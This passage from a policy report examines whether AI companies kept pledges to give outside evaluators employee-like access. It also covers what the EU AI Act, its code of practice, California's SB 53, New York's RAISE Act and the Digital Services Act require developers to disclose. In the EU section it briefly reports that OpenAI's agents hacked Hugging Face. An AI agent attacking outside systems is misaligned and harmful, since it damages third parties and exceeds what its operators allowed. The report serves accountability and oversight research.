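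"Employee-like" is also vague, since a company's receptionist and its head of research have very different access. Six days after the pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

That announcement named the consultancy Accenture as the first partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*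 (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

Anthropic kept its chief executive's promise, at least in form, in about a month. METR is a more convincing choice than Accenture. Anthropic itself wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and its plan to spend $1 billion on its partnership with Anthropic gives it good reason to keep Anthropic happy.

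Whether METR's access resembles an employee's is harder to judge. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of research speed, but that study began in August, a month before the pledge, so it is a poor guide to the new terms. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and criticising them publicly, since well before September. The pledge was probably easier to keep because it extended an existing relationship.

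By November, Amodei considered the pledge under way and wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### Do OpenAI's pilots keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI announced its four pilots nine weeks after Altman's post. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's own researchers rely on. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance and could get formal company statements about things they had learned informally. It also called the pilots a first phase.

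The evaluators describe a narrower arrangement. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and Apollo's head of research has complained that OpenAI limited the first assignment to part of one model's training. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says it will write two reports and that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the fact or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also keep an employee's candid remark about a problem from the public if neither condition is met.

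Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considered interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an employee would see colleagues arguing about a strange result long before anyone wrote a report on it.

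Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but noted that it presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He found the claim about the Accord plausible but thought OpenAI appeared to be backing away from Altman's pledge.

By early December, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The best evidence is that one of its evaluators says the access falls short of an employee's. OpenAI is right that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, but none are needed to see that employee-level access would normally include talking to other employees. The company may still widen access in a later phase. The pilots are also useful because METR and Apollo can now study training records that outsiders had never seen at OpenAI.

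### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

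The companies agreed to four layers of control, set out in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as hacking. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator carries out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

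The signatories hoped that these layers would give the public confidence in the technology. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg made the same point at the White House. Yet none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The auditor reports to the board, so the public's confidence has to rest on knowing that an audit took place.

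OpenAI's pilots fit this promise much better than they fit Altman's. METR plans to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will check the company's alignment tests, and a board committee will receive its full findings. But the first pilots concentrate on alignment, and the Accord also covers controls against biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI will need other outside work to cover those controls.

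Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The agreement created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day. Amodei told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

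Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors and treated this as a giant loophole in the deal (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her question is a good one, because a company that chooses its own auditor and decides what "independent" means can satisfy the third layer with a firm that will never cause it trouble.

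### Deadlines for appointing auditors

The Accord set no dates. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took up the matter. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

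On December 3 the White House published deadlines that all six companies had accepted. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
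| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines are still voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably check. This could be useful if the auditor helps make the standards stricter, but an auditor that helps write them will later be checking its own work.

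The September text allowed an "auditor or evaluator", while the December list mentions only an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators at work, but it isn't clear whether research groups that take no fee count as hired auditors. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so going by the wording, a company could hire an auditor on time and never tell the public which firm it had chosen.

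Much less is on record about the other four signatories. Google and Meta let METR examine unreleased models in a pilot in the spring of 2026, months before the Accord, but SpaceX and Nvidia did not take part. Google has also tried testing a small model inside a secure enclave. METR's list of model evaluations through September 2026 includes none done in partnership with any of the four. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it earns most of its money from chips, so its auditor may have much less to examine than Google's.

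Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Which promises did companies keep?

Companies were best at keeping promises that had a deadline and that anyone could check. The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 led to twelve frameworks, though some signatories never published one and most of the frameworks committed their companies to little. Deadlines seem to help get documents published and contracts signed, but there is less evidence that they improve what the documents contain.

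Developers may also be more likely to keep a promise that names the recipient. Amodei gave METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind, and METR had its new access within five weeks. But METR staff were already working at Anthropic when he wrote, so naming METR may have reflected that relationship more than it strengthened the promise.

The September pledges come closest to allowing a fair comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they suggest that a pledge's wording matters less than one might hope. Amodei and Altman used almost the same phrase on the same day, but Anthropic has since announced employee-like access for METR, while OpenAI has offered what its own evaluators describe as less access. Something other than wording must explain the difference, perhaps Anthropic's longer history with METR or its wish to look responsible before selling shares.

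This analysis draws on a handful of promises from an overlapping group of companies, and the companies themselves supplied most of the evidence about whether they kept them. That is far too little to show that a date or a named recipient makes a company keep its word. Precise wording does at least let outsiders tell when a company has broken a promise. "Employee-like" was just precise enough for OpenAI's critics to make their case, but nobody could make a similar case about "as appropriate".

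The December 31 deadline will be a better test, because six companies with very different records have promised the same thing by that date. It will be easy to pass, since a company need only sign a contract with an auditor of its choice.

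## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The European Union and California can fine developers that withhold certain information about their most capable models, and New York will be able to do so from January 1, 2027. The promises that AI companies made at the White House carry no fines. The laws mostly require developers to publish summaries and to give a regulator more detail in confidence. None of them gives outside researchers a right to examine a model, although a separate EU law, included in the last row of the table for comparison, gives researchers a right to data from large online platforms.

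| Law | What the public gets | What a regulator gets | What outside researchers get | When | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documents on request, incident reports, the model itself on demand | Nothing directly | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports | Access for evaluators the developer selects | Mostly by a model's release | None of its own |
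| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | Reports by release, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Incident reports | Nothing | From January 2027, incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
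| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Nothing under this article | Data needed to check compliance | Platform data for approved projects | By a deadline the regulator sets | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### What the AI Act itself requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Enforcement then began on schedule. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

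The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The developer has to show these documents to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities only if they ask. It must also give separate information to companies that build products on the model. The public gets a summary of the training data, but the summary contains little about safety.

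Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The text of these duties, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, does not require the developer to bring in an outsider, so a company could comply with the wording by doing all the testing itself.

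The Act may also not cover models that a company never sells. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer has to consider risks from developing a model it later releases, but a model it keeps for its own research may fall outside these rules. Apollo Research bases its case for embedded evaluators on the danger from such models.

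### How the code brings in outsiders

The requirement for outside testing comes from the voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to testing each model for systemic risks before release and having independent external evaluators do so too.

An evaluator must understand the risk it is evaluating, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. It must be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management, and the developer must not control how it reaches its conclusions. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, should easily meet the financial part of that test, but a consultancy that earned much of its income from one AI company might not.

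Developers that sign the code commit to giving these evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. Adequate access can include activations, gradients, chains of thought and a helpful-only model, but only "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, so a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is appropriate. The chapter's best-known figure, at least 20 business days for most evaluations, is an example rather than a fixed minimum. Anthropic has signed the code, and Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. That alone does not show that Anthropic broke the code, since other evaluators may have had longer.

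A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect it to be more dangerous. This exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of an existing model, but a company's most capable new model would rarely qualify.

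The second exception applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. An honest company could fail to find an evaluator because there are so few specialists, but a company could also fail because it offered terms no good evaluator would accept, and the AI Office would have to work out which had happened. The two exceptions can also combine. If a model passes its assessment without an outside evaluator because none was available, the developer can use it as the safe comparison for a later model, which then needs no outside evaluator either.

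In both cases the developer must justify itself in a model report, which goes to the AI Office by the time the model is released. The Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. Signatories may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report contains all the test results relevant to the model's risks, the system prompt, a description of the access evaluators had, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but an outside researcher checking a published score has no right to see any of them. The public gets a summary with sensitive commercial information removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

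### A limited safe harbour

The code also covers testing after release. Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria they use to assess applications for access. The exception for similarly safe models also applies.

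Signatories promise not to train on the evaluators' material without permission, a guarantee companies have often refused to give. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow basic rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. A developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make the danger worse.

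These terms resemble both the legal and the technical parts of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they protect only the evaluators a developer has selected. They do not cover a graduate student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account, or an evaluator whose application the developer rejects. Under the code, rejected evaluators cannot appeal.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

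The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has accepted the provisions on outside evaluators but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

Meta has not signed the code of practice, but it still has to obey the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Because Article 55 does not mention outside testers, the developer could argue that testing by its own staff is enough, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to accept that. Signing doesn't guarantee that a developer will give outsiders generous access, and developers can give access without signing, as Meta did when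 it let METR use unreleased models in the spring of 2026.

Signatories that break the code lose a convenient way to prove that they comply with the Act, but they do not automatically face a fine. The Commission can then investigate whether they have broken the Act itself, and it considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

### The AI Office's power to look for itself

Regulators have much stronger rights than researchers do. The AI Office can demand documents from any developer of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

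The Act mentions access through an API and to source code, but leaves the details to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10. Under that regulation, the European Commission can ask for the weights, the computers that host the model and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Its access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Amodei and Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access" about a month after the regulation took effect.

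The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Private evaluators have mostly had to accept that the developer can watch their tests.

A developer can object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with the developer under investigation, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against experts but do not disqualify them. This could disadvantage METR and Apollo Research, whose recent agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave them the experience the Commission would want.

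These experts investigate the Commission's questions and must keep what they learn confidential. The regulation gives them no right to publish. The public might learn the outcome through a fine or a restriction on the model without seeing the evidence behind it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information, or up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a developer has broken the Act, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

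Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. For comparison, METR spent eleven weeks on mainly one question at one company.

In its first formal requests, in August, the Office asked developers for information. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

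An earlier incident shows how much the EU depends on companies to report incidents themselves. The code gives a signatory five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cyberattack involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The attack became public in July, just before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It is unclear whether the reporting duty covered models that OpenAI was still testing internally.

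### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The framework must also describe how the company uses outsiders to assess those risks. The company must follow its framework and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Before SB 53, a company could weaken its voluntary framework without explanation and risk only criticism.

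California requires large developers to publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A company that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. Companies promised something similar in Seoul, but California can now punish them for false statements.

Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Evaluators have had to negotiate similar terms for their own reports.

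California's Office of Emergency Services receives the more sensitive material. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The EU's definition of a model does not clearly cover internal use. But a summary written by the developer is much weaker evidence than the transcripts and staff interviews that embedded evaluators have obtained.

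Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a finding that it had misled the public could do more damage. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has broken such a rule unless they see its private records, as METR did at Anthropic.

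New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers don't have to comply until January 1, 2027.

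Neither state requires developers to give outside evaluators access. California came closer with SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires developers to let the government or anyone else review a model before release. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

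Both efforts had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The same day, as the companies signed the White House Accord, a Republican senator's objection blocked an AI safety bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count two bills that Republican senators stopped from being fast-tracked that month. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Senator Mark Warner has vowed to keep pushing his bill. A single senator can block fast-tracking, so these defeats don't show how the full Senate would vote.

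A federal law that overrides state laws, known as pre-emption, could leave researchers with less information than they have now. If Congress replaced SB 53 with confidential federal reviews, a government agency might see much more, but the public would lose the frameworks and model reports. A federal law could also keep those documents public and add a right of access for evaluators. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

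States can also go to court. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In a case like this, a court could order outside scrutiny of one company without a new statute.

### Employees who speak up

Researchers with no right to look inside a company depend partly on people who work there. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. Employees without such a safety role have to rely on California's more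 general whistleblower law.

Outside evaluators and researchers are not on that list. The three people OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, so this part of SB 53 would probably not have protected them even if they had been reporting a real danger.

The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel for people who work with developers. The directive protects reports to authorities and, in narrower circumstances, public disclosure, for example when someone reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. That could protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an evaluator in an emergency. An employee with a less urgent concern is safer reporting it to the AI Office, which may then keep the information confidential.

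### Why platform researchers have a stronger claim

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants internal data from one of them applies to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, or a platform's efforts to reduce one, and promise to publish their results where the public can read them for free.

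If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A separate provision lets qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, study publicly accessible data without this approval.

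No AI law in the EU, California or New York works this way. The promise of free access in the EU's code comes closest, and it is better in one respect, because it covers the model itself, including a version with few safeguards. But under the code the developer writes the criteria and chooses the evaluators, while under Article 40 a public body does both. The AI Act lets anyone, including a researcher whom a developer has turned away, complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation, but a complaint doesn't give the researcher access to the model. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the Commission must let them comment before it closes proceedings that their complaint started.

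Some AI products could also come under Article 40. If the Commission designates a chatbot's search function as a very large search engine, approved researchers can request data about that service, which might show how it chooses its sources or how people use it. Legislators wrote the article with platforms in mind, though, so researchers probably couldn't use it to obtain weights or checkpoints.

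The platform law also shows that a legal right can take years to turn into access. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, but the route for approved researchers opened only in October 2025, after the Commission had settled the detailed rules. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.
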